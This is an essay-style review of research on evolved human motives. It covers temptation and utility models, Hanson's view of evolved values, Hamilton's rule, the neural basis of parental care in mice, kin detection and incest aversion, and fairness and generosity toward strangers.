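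This helps to explain why some fears are out of proportion to the danger. Rayo and Robson consider a hiker crossing Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the many river crossings are more dangerous. An inborn fear of bears can safely overrule the hiker's judgement because there is hardly ever a good reason to approach one. But the hiker often has good reason to cross a river, and can see how deep it is. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar point about blinking, which we can put off for only a few seconds. It is hard to imagine learning anything that would make it wise to wait longer.

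It also means that people shouldn't need to like something when they understand its results. Someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship as well.

Rayo and Robson extend their model to two people who choose one after the other. The second person can't see what the first one knows, but can see what the first one does, which is useful evidence about conditions they share. With the variances above, if the first person does one unit more of something, the second should do about 0.83 units more. Selection could therefore favour a desire to keep up with the neighbours, even if nobody gained anything from high rank.

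In both models, though, individuals still want descendants, along with food and other things. The models explain why people don't want only descendants, but not why so few try to have as many as they can. The best answer may be an extreme case that Rayo and Robson mention, in which an individual's own information is worthless. The right utility function then gives no weight to offspring and depends only on the built-in likings. People who didn't know what inclusive fitness was, or how food and illness affected it, must have been close to that extreme.

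### Cashews on the table

A utility function of this kind can make people want to avoid things they like. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of cashews, which are hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry. Many people would rather not have the bowl in front of them, even if they expect to resist the cashews. This is strange if cashews have a fixed value, because removing an option someone would refuse anyway should make no difference.

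Samuelson and Swinkels explain this by comparing a steak on the table with one that a hunter would have to go out and get. The hunter can learn a lot about today's hunt, such as where the animals are and how dangerous they look, so if he thinks he should stay at home, he is probably right. He is a worse judge of whether he needs to eat, because a famine may come next year even after many good years. It would therefore help if a steak attracted him more strongly when it was in front of him. Selection could produce this by making him uncomfortable when he leaves it uneaten.

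Suppose eating a steak is worth 2 to a diner, leaving one uneaten in front of him is worth −3, and he thinks eating it will do him 4 units of harm. His total is −2 if he eats it and −3 if he refuses, so he eats it, but he wishes he had stayed away from the restaurant, which would have left him at 0. An addict who takes a longer route home to avoid a bar may be dealing with the same problem.

Most writers attribute such conflicts to the difference between our ancestors' surroundings and ours. Samuelson and Swinkels agree that this difference helps to explain why people overeat, but in their model the conflict arises even in the environment where the diner's utility function evolved. The model shows only that selection could have favoured temptation. They give everyday examples but don't test their explanation against rival ones.

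In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) offer a related explanation of why people choose things they end up enjoying less than they expected. They argue that selection may have favoured one utility for making choices and another for experiencing the results. This resembles Berridge's division between wanting and liking, but they reached it by asking how an organism should plan over time rather than by doing experiments on dopamine.

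### Rewards for simulated learners

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used simulated learners to test whether fitness itself is the best reward for an animal that learns from rewards. Each learner began with no knowledge of its world and learned during its life from the rewards its reward function gave it. The researchers separately measured its fitness, which depended on how well it fed itself. They then searched many reward functions for the one whose learners had the highest average fitness.

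The best reward functions included things that the measure of fitness left out. In one simulated world, fitness depended only on hunger, but learners could not eat while they were thirsty. The best reward function also took account of thirst, so learners found out sooner that they needed to drink. In another world, food appeared in boxes only in the second half of a learner's life. The best reward function also rewarded opening boxes, so learners already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

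These learners' worlds were tiny, and their designers chose which reward functions to try. But a reward for opening boxes is useful even without the misread clues that Samuelson and Swinkels's result depends on, because life is short and learning takes time. Curiosity and play could plausibly have evolved for the same reason.

### Hanson's prediction

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that people have a jumble of desires, but doubts that it will last. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) argues that selection favours creatures that act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted as many descendants as possible. Their actual beliefs and desires can be different, as long as they lead to roughly the same behaviour in the environments where selection took place.

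In those environments, a woman who loved sex and babies might have acted much like one who wanted descendants. We can tell them apart because contraception changed the environment, much as Robinson and Berridge changed the state of their rats. A woman who wanted only descendants would have used contraception, if at all, to space her children so that more of them survived, but many women have used it to have fewer children.

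The food example shows how a built-in liking can mislead people when their environment changes. Roast meat had an *m* of 3, so the built-in liking for it is 12. Someone with this liking will eat the meat unless *s* falls below −12. This caution about one's own judgement is sensible while the ancestral average is a good guide. If most people now get too much fat, the average is a bad guide, but the liking is still 12.

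Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. He argues that when conditions vary a lot, creatures that hold this aim explicitly will be better at working out how to achieve it. The arithmetic partly supports him. If conditions changed so much that the variance around the ancestral average rose from 1 to 16, the best liking would fall from 4*m* to *m*/4. People would then do better to rely mainly on their own estimates of what leads to descendants.

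According to Hanson, this would happen under almost any social arrangement. If mobs punished anyone who broke their rules, selection would favour people who pleased the mob in order to reproduce. If a government controlled who could have children, selection would favour people who gained influence over the government. People who care about other things can keep pursuing them, but Hanson thinks tendencies like theirs will become rarer. He thinks only a strong government covering the whole civilisation could prevent this, by stopping or nearly stopping evolution, and that the drawbacks would be too great. He concedes that maximising reproduction might also serve other values in some stable situations, though these could be hard to maintain.

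Hanson's prediction requires that people differ in how much they want descendants and pass those differences on through genes or culture. Selection might also take an easier route, such as strengthening people's love of babies or their wish for a large family, without giving anyone the abstract goal of having descendants. Hanson could reply that these desires would no longer lead people to have the most descendants when conditions changed again. But by Samuelson and Swinkels's argument, wanting only descendants is best for creatures that understand the consequences of their actions perfectly. People do not, so they would probably still enjoy other things, such as food, for their own sake.

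Hanson later went further, claiming that adaptation is our deepest value. Part of the case for this is that people often change their tastes and opinions to suit their circumstances, for instance to gain status. But in that example the person wants status, and changing opinions is a way to get it. The word "adaptation" alone also leaves unclear what people are supposed to be adapting to, and for what purpose.

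The main objection is that the claim confuses the process that produced a value with what the value is about. A music college that admits students by audition will fill up with people who play well, most of whom love music but don't love auditions. Similarly, natural selection can make love of children and enjoyment of food common without giving people any desire to be selected. Someone could still value having as many descendants as possible, such as a man who donated sperm as often as he could because he wanted to spread his genes. But we would learn this from what he sought and thought worth seeking, and the same kind of evidence shows that most people want something else.

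## Love of kin and aversion to incest

Parents' love for their children has helped genes to spread, though parents need not care about genes. Love for brothers, sisters and cousins can do so too, since relatives carry copies of the same genes. Sex between close relatives tends to hinder that spread. Most people carry some harmful genes that do no damage in a single copy, and the children of close relatives are more likely to get two copies. We might therefore expect people to have evolved not to want sex with close relatives, and to help them more than other people.

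### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene that makes its carriers help relatives will spread. Suppose each act of help costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the relative *b* extra offspring. Let *r*, the relatedness, be the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of the gene from a shared ancestor, and let *p* be the proportion of the population that carries the gene. A relative who did not inherit it that way is like anyone else, and carries it with probability *p*. So the chance that the relative carries it is

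*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*

To keep the algebra short, suppose that offspring always carry their parent's version of the gene. The help then adds *b* offspring, of whom this fraction carry the gene, and costs *c* offspring, all of whom would have carried it. The gene becomes more common if its gain is greater than its existing share, *p*, of the whole change in numbers:

*b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c* > *p*(*b* − *c*)

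Multiplying out and cancelling leaves (1 − *p*)(*rb* − *c*) > 0. Since *p* is less than 1, this comes to Hamilton's rule:

*rb* > *c*

The frequency *p* has dropped out, so the rule is the same whether the gene is rare or common.

If a man got a gene from his mother, the probability that she passed the same copy to his sister is ½. The same goes for genes from his father, so *r* for full siblings is ½. For a first cousin, there are three steps. The man's copy came from the parent who links him to his cousin with a probability of ½, that parent's sibling has it with a probability of ½, and the sibling passed it on to the cousin with a probability of ½. Multiplying these gives ⅛. A gene that leads its carrier to have one fewer child will therefore spread if a sibling has more than two extra children as a result, or a cousin more than eight.

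Most help lowers the helper's expected number of children by much less than one. Suppose sharing food in a bad season lowers it by 0.2 and raises the relative's by 1. The gene spreads if the relative is a sibling, because *rb* is 0.5, but not if the relative is a cousin, because *rb* is then only 0.125. If the helper has plenty of food and the loss falls to 0.1, the gene spreads through helping cousins too.

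So the rule predicts motives that depend on need and on what the helper gives up, as well as on kinship. Parents and children are as closely related as full siblings are, yet most parents would do more for a baby than for a grown-up brother. The benefit of helping can explain this difference, because a baby would die without care and the brother would not.

The rule leaves open whether the helper feels anything. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) cites effects of relatedness in social amoebas and plants, which presumably don't feel love. The rule also leaves open how an animal can know who its relatives are, and whether it needs to know.

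### Mice that attack pups and mice that groom them

A rat short of sodium seeks the salt water it used to reject, and a female rat's response to pups can change in a similar way. Female rats that have never mated find strange pups unpleasant. But *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) reports that they will look after pups if researchers first give them the hormones of a female that has just given birth. Continuous contact with pups has the same effect.

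In laboratory mice, by contrast, virgin females care for pups without training, while virgin males usually attack them. Mating gradually changes the males. Wu and colleagues found that males still attacked pups one or two days after mating and at 10 to 12 days. At 17 to 20 days, just before their own young were due, they no longer attacked, and half of them behaved like fathers. By 25 to 27 days, all of them did. A male with this timing doesn't need to recognise his own young, because the pups he meets while he is gentle are likely to be his.

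Wu and colleagues looked for the cells responsible for parental care in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Many of the neurons active there during this care contained galanin, a small molecule that neurons use as a signal. To test whether parental care depended on these neurons, the researchers injected a virus that makes a toxin only inside galanin neurons. The toxin killed about 60 per cent of them on average.

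Virgin females that lost more than half of these neurons largely stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Most mothers with similar losses failed to bring their pups back to the nest. Among males tested three weeks after mating, only 2 of 14 with heavy losses behaved like fathers, compared with 9 of 12 others. But neither the mothers nor the mated males attacked pups, so mating must also suppress attacks in a way that doesn't depend on these neurons. Destroying a different group of neurons in the same area had no effect on male parenting.

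Wu and colleagues then activated the galanin neurons, but only in males. They made the neurons sensitive to light and switched a light on whenever a virgin male touched a pup with his snout. The six males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light and in 18 of 19 without it. With the light on, they also groomed the pups at length, but they did not show the rest of a parent's behaviour. Fathers given the same treatment groomed the pups more but crouched over them less.

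Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, explain why the light might have produced only part of the behaviour. They found that the galanin neurons form largely separate groups, each connected to different parts of the brain. They stimulated three of these connections one at a time.

The first connection runs to a midbrain region that helps to control movement. Stimulating it made both sexes groom pups more and stopped virgin males from attacking, but it didn't make mice try harder to reach pups. The second connection runs to an area rich in dopamine neurons. When Kohl and colleagues put a barrier between the mice and the pups, stimulating this connection made both sexes climb over the barrier more often. It didn't change how they treated the pups on the other side, and virgin males still attacked. In virgin females, blocking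 the first connection reduced grooming, and blocking the second reduced climbing.

In these mice, being drawn to pups is different from being kind to them. This resembles Berridge's separation of wanting from liking, although nobody measured whether the mice enjoyed anything. When Kohl and colleagues recorded from the neurons behind the climbing result during ordinary parenting, they saw no clear change in activity in most mice, so artificial stimulation may exaggerate what these cells normally do.

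The third connection runs to a region that processes the scents of other animals. Stimulating it made males less aggressive toward other males, and made females less interested in sniffing a male intruder. The connection may help keep other adults from distracting a parent, but blocking it had no effect in virgin females.

Parental care in mice looks like a drive by the tests applied to salt appetite. It has its own machinery, it needs no teaching, and a change in the animal's state can make a mouse that attacked pups care for them instead. The machinery is not perfectly specialised, since males that lost galanin neurons also mated less. It also doesn't detect kin, because the virgin mice in these experiments had no young of their own, and their galanin neurons promoted the care of whatever pups the researchers put in the cage.

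### How far this reaches to people

No one can run these experiments on people. *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour*, a review of this research, reports that the hormone oxytocin appears to improve human parenting, but we can infer little from that about whether people have anything like the three connections in mice.

All mammals feed their young on milk, so care of the young must be older than our species, and evolution is unlikely to have replaced the mechanisms behind it with something unrelated. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), a paper on how to give artificial intelligence human values, goes further and proposes that those values consist of mammalian values, human thought and several thousand years of culture. This is plausible as a rough account of where parental love comes from.

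The details are less certain to hold across species. In medaka, a small fish, one group of galanin neurons in the same brain area is found almost only in males. Yamashita, Takeuchi and colleagues (2020), in *Male-predominant galanin mediates androgen-dependent aggressive chases in medaka*, found that males without galanin chased each other much less. So a type of cell that makes male mice gentler seems to help make male medaka aggressive. Fish are distant relatives of ours, but Wu and colleagues point out that even closely related species differ greatly in how much fathers care for their young.

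Human love also has features that the mouse experiments don't address. Mouse fathers lose interest in pups at about the time of weaning, while people love their children for decades. People also love one particular child and would not accept another in exchange. Adoptive parents love children they did not give birth to, but this can be consistent with a theory of drives, since the virgin rats also became maternal through contact with pups. Research on people is still needed to explain why love lasts and why it attaches to one person.

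### Telling who is a brother or sister

Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour generosity to siblings only if people can tell who their siblings are. People can't see which genes they share, and a child can't learn which signs indicate kinship by trial and error, because checking a guess would require already knowing who the relatives are. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that selection must have determined which signs people use.

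They propose two cues. The first is seeing one's own mother feed and carry a newborn, who is almost certainly a sibling. Younger children can't use this cue to identify older siblings, because they weren't alive when those siblings were babies. They have to rely on the second cue, which is how long they live with someone while parents are looking after them both. On this theory, the brain combines the cues into a single estimate of kinship for each familiar person, and a higher estimate makes people both more generous to that person and more averse to having sex with them.

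Lieberman and colleagues tested this by giving questionnaires to more than 600 people, most of them around 20 years old. One group of 154 reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month, and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Other participants said how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a brother or sister of the opposite sex. Some also ranked 19 acts by strangers, including sex between a brother and sister, by how wrong they considered them.

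The researchers counted someone as having the mother cue if the two siblings had lived together since the younger one's birth and the older was certain that they had the same mother. They then measured how well years of living together predicted each answer. The figures below are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Answer | Mother cue absent | Mother cue present |
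|---|---|---|
| Favours and willingness to give a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Wrongness of incest between strangers | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (ranked) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling (rated, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

The last row leaves out women because nearly all of them gave the highest possible rating.

People without the mother cue were more generous to siblings they had lived with for longer, and more averse to incest with them. For people with the cue, years together made no clear difference, and generosity was high from the start. People without it had to live with a sibling for roughly 14 to 18 years to reach the same level of generosity. Among older siblings alone, the mother cue still predicted generosity after the researchers controlled for years together (0.22), but years together barely predicted generosity after they controlled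 for the mother cue (0.04).

This pattern is the main evidence for a single estimate. Lieberman and colleagues argue that if each cue acted directly on generosity and aversion, the effects should add up, and extra years would matter for everyone. Instead, one cue cancels the other for both motives, which have little else in common. The argument is good, but it hasn't been tested directly. The questions about generosity and incest went to different people, so nobody checked whether a person who is unusually generous to one sibling is also unusually averse to sex with that sibling. The contrast between the columns is also weaker for moral judgements, where chance could explain it (p = 0.12).

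Years of living together predicted the answers better than beliefs about who was a biological relative, even when people knew that a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise found that living together influenced sibling relationships more than genetic relatedness did. If people were kind to siblings because of a principle such as "help your blood relatives", knowing that a sibling was not a blood relative should have made more difference.

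All this evidence is correlational, and families whose children live together for a long time differ from other families in many ways. They may be more stable or more religious. Lieberman and colleagues found that years spent living with a same-sex sibling did not predict how harshly people judged incest. This partly answers the objection, because those years should reflect a family's stability just as well. But the comparison included only 30 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

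### Marriages between children who grew up together

Lieberman and colleagues built on the work of the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck, who proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an inborn aversion to sex with each other. He did not think an instinct could distinguish relatives from non-relatives, so the aversion should also arise between unrelated children who grow up together. Freud held that people naturally desire members of their own family and that only the incest taboo restrains them. Most social scientists rejected Westermarck's idea for much of the twentieth century.

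Two unusual customs later provided a test. In Israeli kibbutzim, children of the same age used to live together in a children's house, where they ate, bathed and slept. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up in kibbutzim. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, reports that only 14 of the couples came from the same peer group. (Shepher's original abstract, which PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* page reproduces, gives none at all.)

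The other custom comes from Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her as their son's future wife. In the more usual arranged marriage, the couple first met on their wedding day. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, summarise the anthropologist Arthur Wolf's work on more than 14,000 Taiwanese marriages. Couples who met at the wedding had 25 per cent more children than couples who had grown up together, who were two and a half times as likely to divorce. In a smaller study of a Lebanese village, Justine McCabe examined marriages between a man and his father's brother's daughter, who had often been his childhood companion. These couples had 23 per cent fewer children than other couples and four times the rate of divorce.

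Each of these findings has other possible explanations. The kibbutz figure may be low because each peer group was small and its members could also marry people from other groups or other kibbutzim, or people they met in the army. In 1985 John Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data and found about as many marriages within peer groups as one would expect from the number of partners available. Girls may also have preferred older boys. In Taiwan, the adopted girls may have resented their treatment in the household, and their marriages brought less ceremony and status.

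Wolf's best reply is that the age of adoption mattered. The younger the girl was when she arrived, the fewer children the couple had and the more often they divorced, especially if she arrived before age three. None of these marriages had the ceremony, so its absence can't explain the differences among them. Some doubt remains, because separation from her parents at a younger age might have harmed a girl more.

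Marriage and birth records measure desire only indirectly. Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system. More than half remembered strong or moderate attraction to at least one member of their peer group, and almost none described aversion. Most had not acted on the attraction. Many explained that a love affair could have damaged a close group that nobody could easily leave. Shor and Simchai think this concern accounts for much of the avoidance.

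Their critics object that people may overstate such feelings in a face-to-face interview, and that many of the interviewees grew up when kibbutz children were already spending more time with their families. Shor, who has defended his side throughout the dispute, answers that kibbutz society disapproved of these attractions, so people were more likely to hide them than to invent them. All the interviewees had also lived in the full communal system until at least the age of six. He concedes that the interviews didn't compare these attractions with attraction to outsiders. Someone attracted to a childhood companion might still have been more attracted to a stranger.

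In 2012 Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim. By Shor's account, men who had lived longer with a female peer found the idea of sex with her less appealing, as Westermarck would predict, but women who had lived longer with a male peer found it more appealing. Both sexes were far more averse to sex with a sibling, although they had seen much less of their siblings than of their peers. Shor takes this as evidence that people follow a social script about siblings. The theory of two cues could also explain this aversion in older siblings, who might have seen their mother with the new baby, but not in younger ones.

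Westermarck's claim that growing up together produces outright aversion does not fit these interviews, but a weaker claim, that it reduces desire on average, does. The weaker claim is the best explanation for the effect of age in Taiwan, and it is compatible with couples marrying and having children anyway. It is less clear when the effect occurs. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total number of years two children lived together predicted aversion better than the age at which they began living together. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found evidence for an early sensitive period in men who lacked the mother cue. Their aversion was stronger when they and their sister were less than about three years apart in age.

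### From disgust to a rule for others

A woman's disgust at the thought of sex with her brother gives her a reason to avoid it, but it doesn't obviously explain why she would object to incest between people she doesn't know. Westermarck thought that shared disgust led to moral disapproval, and disapproval to laws. Shor and Simchai point out that this is a separate claim, which could be false even if he was right about the aversion.

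People condemn incest even between strangers. In the ranking of 19 acts by Lieberman and colleagues, participants placed consensual sex between a brother and sister slightly above assault with a weapon. Harm alone does not easily explain this ranking. Participants who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex judged incest more harshly, but not bank robbery or speeding. An earlier paper, *Does morality have a biological basis?* (2003), had found a similar link, even when the siblings were not biologically related. People seem to imagine committing the act themselves, then judge strangers by how the thought makes them feel. Lieberman and colleagues therefore regard the moral judgement as a by-product of the aversion.

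Another possibility is that selection favoured the judgement directly. If a woman's brother and sister have a sickly child together, she loses the healthy nephews and nieces that each might have had with someone else, so stopping them would raise her inclusive fitness. *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement* (Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila, 2012) studied 663 people and found that aversion tracked these losses in fitness, whether or not the participants themselves were involved in the imagined incest. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* also found, in a large population sample, that self-involvement made little difference, but the paper accepts that cultural norms could be responsible. The fitness argument works for incest among the objector's relatives, but it doesn't explain objections to incest between strangers,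 whose children don't affect the objector's fitness, unless the feeling extends from the family to everyone else.

In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, women's disgust and moral judgement varied with how long they had lived with a sister but not with how long they had lived with a brother, the reverse of what Lieberman and colleagues had found. The paper suggests that a sister would bear more of the costs of an incestuous pregnancy, and that people may empathise more with their own sex. Either explanation may be true, but, as with the two species of bluebird, a theory that can explain opposite results gets little support from either result. The sample was small, so chance is also a serious possibility.

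Even a solid link between upbringing and judgement would explain only why some people condemn incest more than others, not why societies have a rule against it. Some people do commit incest, which answers an old objection to Westermarck, that nobody needs a law against something nobody wants to do. According to *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do. A rule against incest therefore has a use, and most of the people who support it give up very little, because they have no wish to break it. The aversion may help the rule to spread in this way without being its only source.

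Rules about incest don't always match people's feelings. Parents in Taiwan arranged marriages between young people who had grown up as brother and sister, and families in McCabe's village favoured a kind of cousin marriage that often turned out badly. Kibbutz members judged sex between classmates much less severely than sex between siblings. People learn from their society what counts as incest, but the disgust that makes these rules easy to accept may be largely built in.

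### The girl and the puppy

Mechanisms that recognise kin by signs sometimes respond to those signs in non-kin. Helping a stepbrother with his homework is one example. Pugh gives another, a little girl who wants to protect a puppy because its "cute" features stir the same feelings in her as a baby's would, even though she knows it is not a baby. Her relatedness to the puppy is zero, so Hamilton's rule would not favour any sacrifice for it.

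Pugh answers that the rule applies to the mechanism, not to each act it produces. Suppose the girl's tenderness leads her to spend nine hours looking after her baby brother and one hour looking after the puppy, and that each hour lowers her fitness by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 5. An hour with her brother is worth ½ × 5 − 1, or 1.5, and the hour with the puppy is worth −1. The total is 12.5, so genes for such tenderness will spread, although one hour in ten is wasted by this measure.

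A more discriminating girl, who ignored the puppy, would do better if she still responded to her brother every time. But if her feelings were so strict that she also failed to respond to him once in nine times, she would have eight good hours, worth 12 in all, and would do slightly worse than the girl who loves puppies. How strict the feelings should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and neglecting a baby can do far more harm than spending an hour with a dog.

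This explanation meets the standard that Buss and colleagues set for by-products, because it names the adaptation and explains why the side effect comes with it. It doesn't account for everything people do with animals, since people also keep dogs to guard houses and herd sheep, and breeders have favoured dogs that people find appealing. It also doesn't make the girl's affection any less real than her love for her brother, since the same feelings produce both. If she later decides that animals deserve care for their own sake, she will be endorsing a feeling that evolved for the care of babies, and learning where it came from may not change her mind.

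## Fairness and generosity towards strangers

The girl felt tenderness towards the puppy because it looked a little like a baby. This kind of resemblance can't explain all generosity towards strangers, because in many experiments the two people never see each other, learn each other's names or deal with each other again. Many share money anyway, and some give up money rather than accept an unfair split.

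Economists study such refusals with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. As *Inequity aversion in dogs* explains, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Responders who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

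In industrial societies, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders refuse offers below 20 per cent about half the time. A selfish proposer might also make high offers. If responders always accept 5 dollars out of 10 but accept 2 dollars only half the time, offering 5 leaves the proposer with 5, while offering 2 leaves an average of 4. The dictator game removes this motive, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. In a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, dictators gave away about 28 per cent on average, although more than a third gave nothing. So the fear of refusal explains only some of the generosity in the ultimatum game, and it doesn't explain why responders refuse low offers.

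### From the Machiguenga to the whale hunters

Most of the early players were university students. Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists took the game to fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results in 2001. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 per cent on average, and responders refused only one offer, although most were low. Offers among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia averaged 58 per cent. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and responders refused some of these offers too. The team attributed these refusals to the fact that accepting a large gift there puts people in debt to the giver.

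Two features of a society predicted its average offer: how much its members bought and sold in markets, and how much they gained in daily life from working with people outside the family. For example, Machiguenga families produce nearly everything they need, while catching a whale takes a whole crew. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, notes that these two features predicted play much better than facts about individual players.

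Fifteen societies is a small sample, and the researchers ranked them on both features by their own judgement. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) also cites later studies that found about as much variation within a single culture as the earlier work had found between cultures. Raihani and Bshary think local population and ecology may explain much of it. Even so, variation on this scale makes a fixed, inborn level of generosity unlikely. It does not rule out a drive, since drives such as salt appetite also change with circumstances. But a drive to get a fair share would not lead anyone to refuse an offer of more than half.

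### Judging an offer and refusing it

In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they accepted or refused offers to split 10 dollars. Unfair offers produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula, an area that also responds to pain and disgust, and people with a stronger response there refused more unfair offers. The response was also stronger when the offer came from a person than when it came from a computer. This fits the idea that a low offer feels bad, but the insula is active in so many situations that researchers can't identify the feeling from its activity.

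*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out that Sanfey's participants refused unfair offers from people more often than from a computer, but still refused many of the computer's. Nobody else would have gained from the computer's unfair split, so a wish to punish a greedy proposer can't be the only reason for refusing.

In 2006, Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex. Participants who received this treatment accepted low offers from people more often than those who received pulses on the left side or a sham treatment, but they still judged the offers to be very unfair. The researchers concluded that this area helps people act on their sense of fairness when they are tempted to take the money. Like the unwilling addict, these participants acted in a way that didn't fit their own judgement, although the researchers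 didn't ask whether they regretted it.

### Cucumber and grapes

Parental care is much older than our species, and a 2003 experiment suggested that fairness might be too. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal trained capuchin monkeys to trade a token for food. The monkeys usually traded when both they and their partner got cucumber. But a monkey that saw its partner get a grape, which capuchins much prefer, often refused to trade or rejected the cucumber, and some threw it at the experimenter. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists similar reports from macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs.

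But a monkey might refuse cucumber simply because it has seen a grape and hoped to get one. To test this, experimenters can put the grape in an empty cage, or show it to both monkeys and then give both of them cucumber. If monkeys object to unequal rewards, they should refuse more often when a partner gets the grape than in either of these cases.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 23 such studies, with 60,430 observations of 18 species. It found no evidence that animals refuse food because a partner is getting something better. The result was the same for capuchins and chimpanzees analysed separately, and for the species in which earlier studies had reported the effect. The first capuchin study had tested only five monkeys, so its result could easily have been due to chance. The meta-analysis covers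 only tasks in which an animal accepts or refuses what it is given, so other kinds of test might still show inequity aversion. It also lacks data from seven eligible papers.

Even a positive result would have been only loosely comparable to the ultimatum game, in which refusing an offer leaves both players equal, with nothing. A monkey that refuses cucumber goes without food while its partner still gets a grape. *Inequity aversion in dogs* makes this point about animal studies in general.

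If other primates really lack an aversion to unequal rewards, people did not simply inherit theirs from an ancestor shared with monkeys. Selection may have produced it since then, or people may learn it. Ritov and colleagues favour an evolutionary origin because children, some as young as four, have given up rewards to avoid getting less than someone else in every culture studied so far.

### How kindness to non-relatives could pay

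Strangers have a relatedness close to zero, so by Hamilton's rule the helper gains nothing through kinship and has to benefit in some other way.

One possibility is that the other person returns the favour. Suppose two people meet repeatedly, and at each meeting each can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting (not helping) always pays more in a single meeting, but both do better if both cooperate. After each meeting, there is a probability *w* that they will meet again, so they meet 1 ÷ (1 − *w*) times on average. The other person plays tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying whatever the partner did last time. Someone who always cooperates gets *b* − *c* at every meeting. Someone who always defects gets *b* once and then nothing. Cooperating is better if

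(*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *w*) > *b*

which simplifies to *wb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, the chance of another meeting has to be more than one in three.

Other people may also reward the helper. Raihani and Bshary review evidence that people choose partners with a reputation for generosity and avoid those who cheat. Being chosen for a profitable partnership may be reward enough, even if nobody repays the original favour. A small favour can also test whether a stranger would make a good partner. As the reputation account predicts, people give more when others can see them. Pictures of eyes have increased giving in some experiments, but others have failed to repeat the result.

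Punishment can make defecting less worthwhile, but the punisher bears the burden while everyone else in the group benefits. Selection should therefore favour people who leave punishment to others. In *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, Krasnow and Delton (2016) describe simulations in which this problem largely disappeared once agents could be slightly willing to punish, rather than only willing or unwilling. If each of 24 people has a probability of only 0.1 of punishing an offence, the chance that at least one does so is about 92 per cent. Willingness to punish evolved in simulated groups of up to 25, provided that offenders behaved better after being punished and the punishers lived long enough to benefit.

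Pugh had already combined reputation and punishment in a theory of three motives that support one another. People feel angry at antisocial behaviour, admire those who cooperate, and want others to admire them. He thought it was easy to see why selection would favour admiring cooperation. If other people want admiration, admiring their helpful behaviour encourages more of it. It is harder to explain why anyone should want admiration, since earning it means making sacrifices for others.

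His answer was that anger led groups to attack antisocial people, drive them out or refuse to share with them, so people who wanted acceptance did better. Selection would also have limited this desire, because someone who cared too much about other people's opinions would have given away too much. Pugh thought the three motives worked well in small communities where everyone knew each other, but less well in cities, where people often deal with strangers they will never hear of again.

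His explanation of the anger itself is weaker. He says that driving out offenders benefits the rest of the group, but members who took no part and ran no risk benefit too. Krasnow and Delton's simulations suggest one possible solution to this problem. Gossip is another, because it can ruin an offender's reputation with little effort or risk for the person who spreads it.

### Is kindness to strangers a mistake?

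None of these benefits is available in a truly anonymous game that people play only once. One explanation for generosity in such games is that it is a by-product of motives that evolved for repeated dealings, where reciprocity and reputation reward generosity. Krasnow and Delton compare this generosity to sexual attraction, which persists even when people use contraception. Travellers similarly tip waiters in cities they will never visit again.

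Opponents call this the "big mistake" hypothesis. They argue that our ancestors did meet strangers, for instance when trading or feuding with other groups, so selection could have shaped how people treated them. People also help less when nobody is watching or when a relationship is about to end, so they can evidently tell when kindness will not benefit them.

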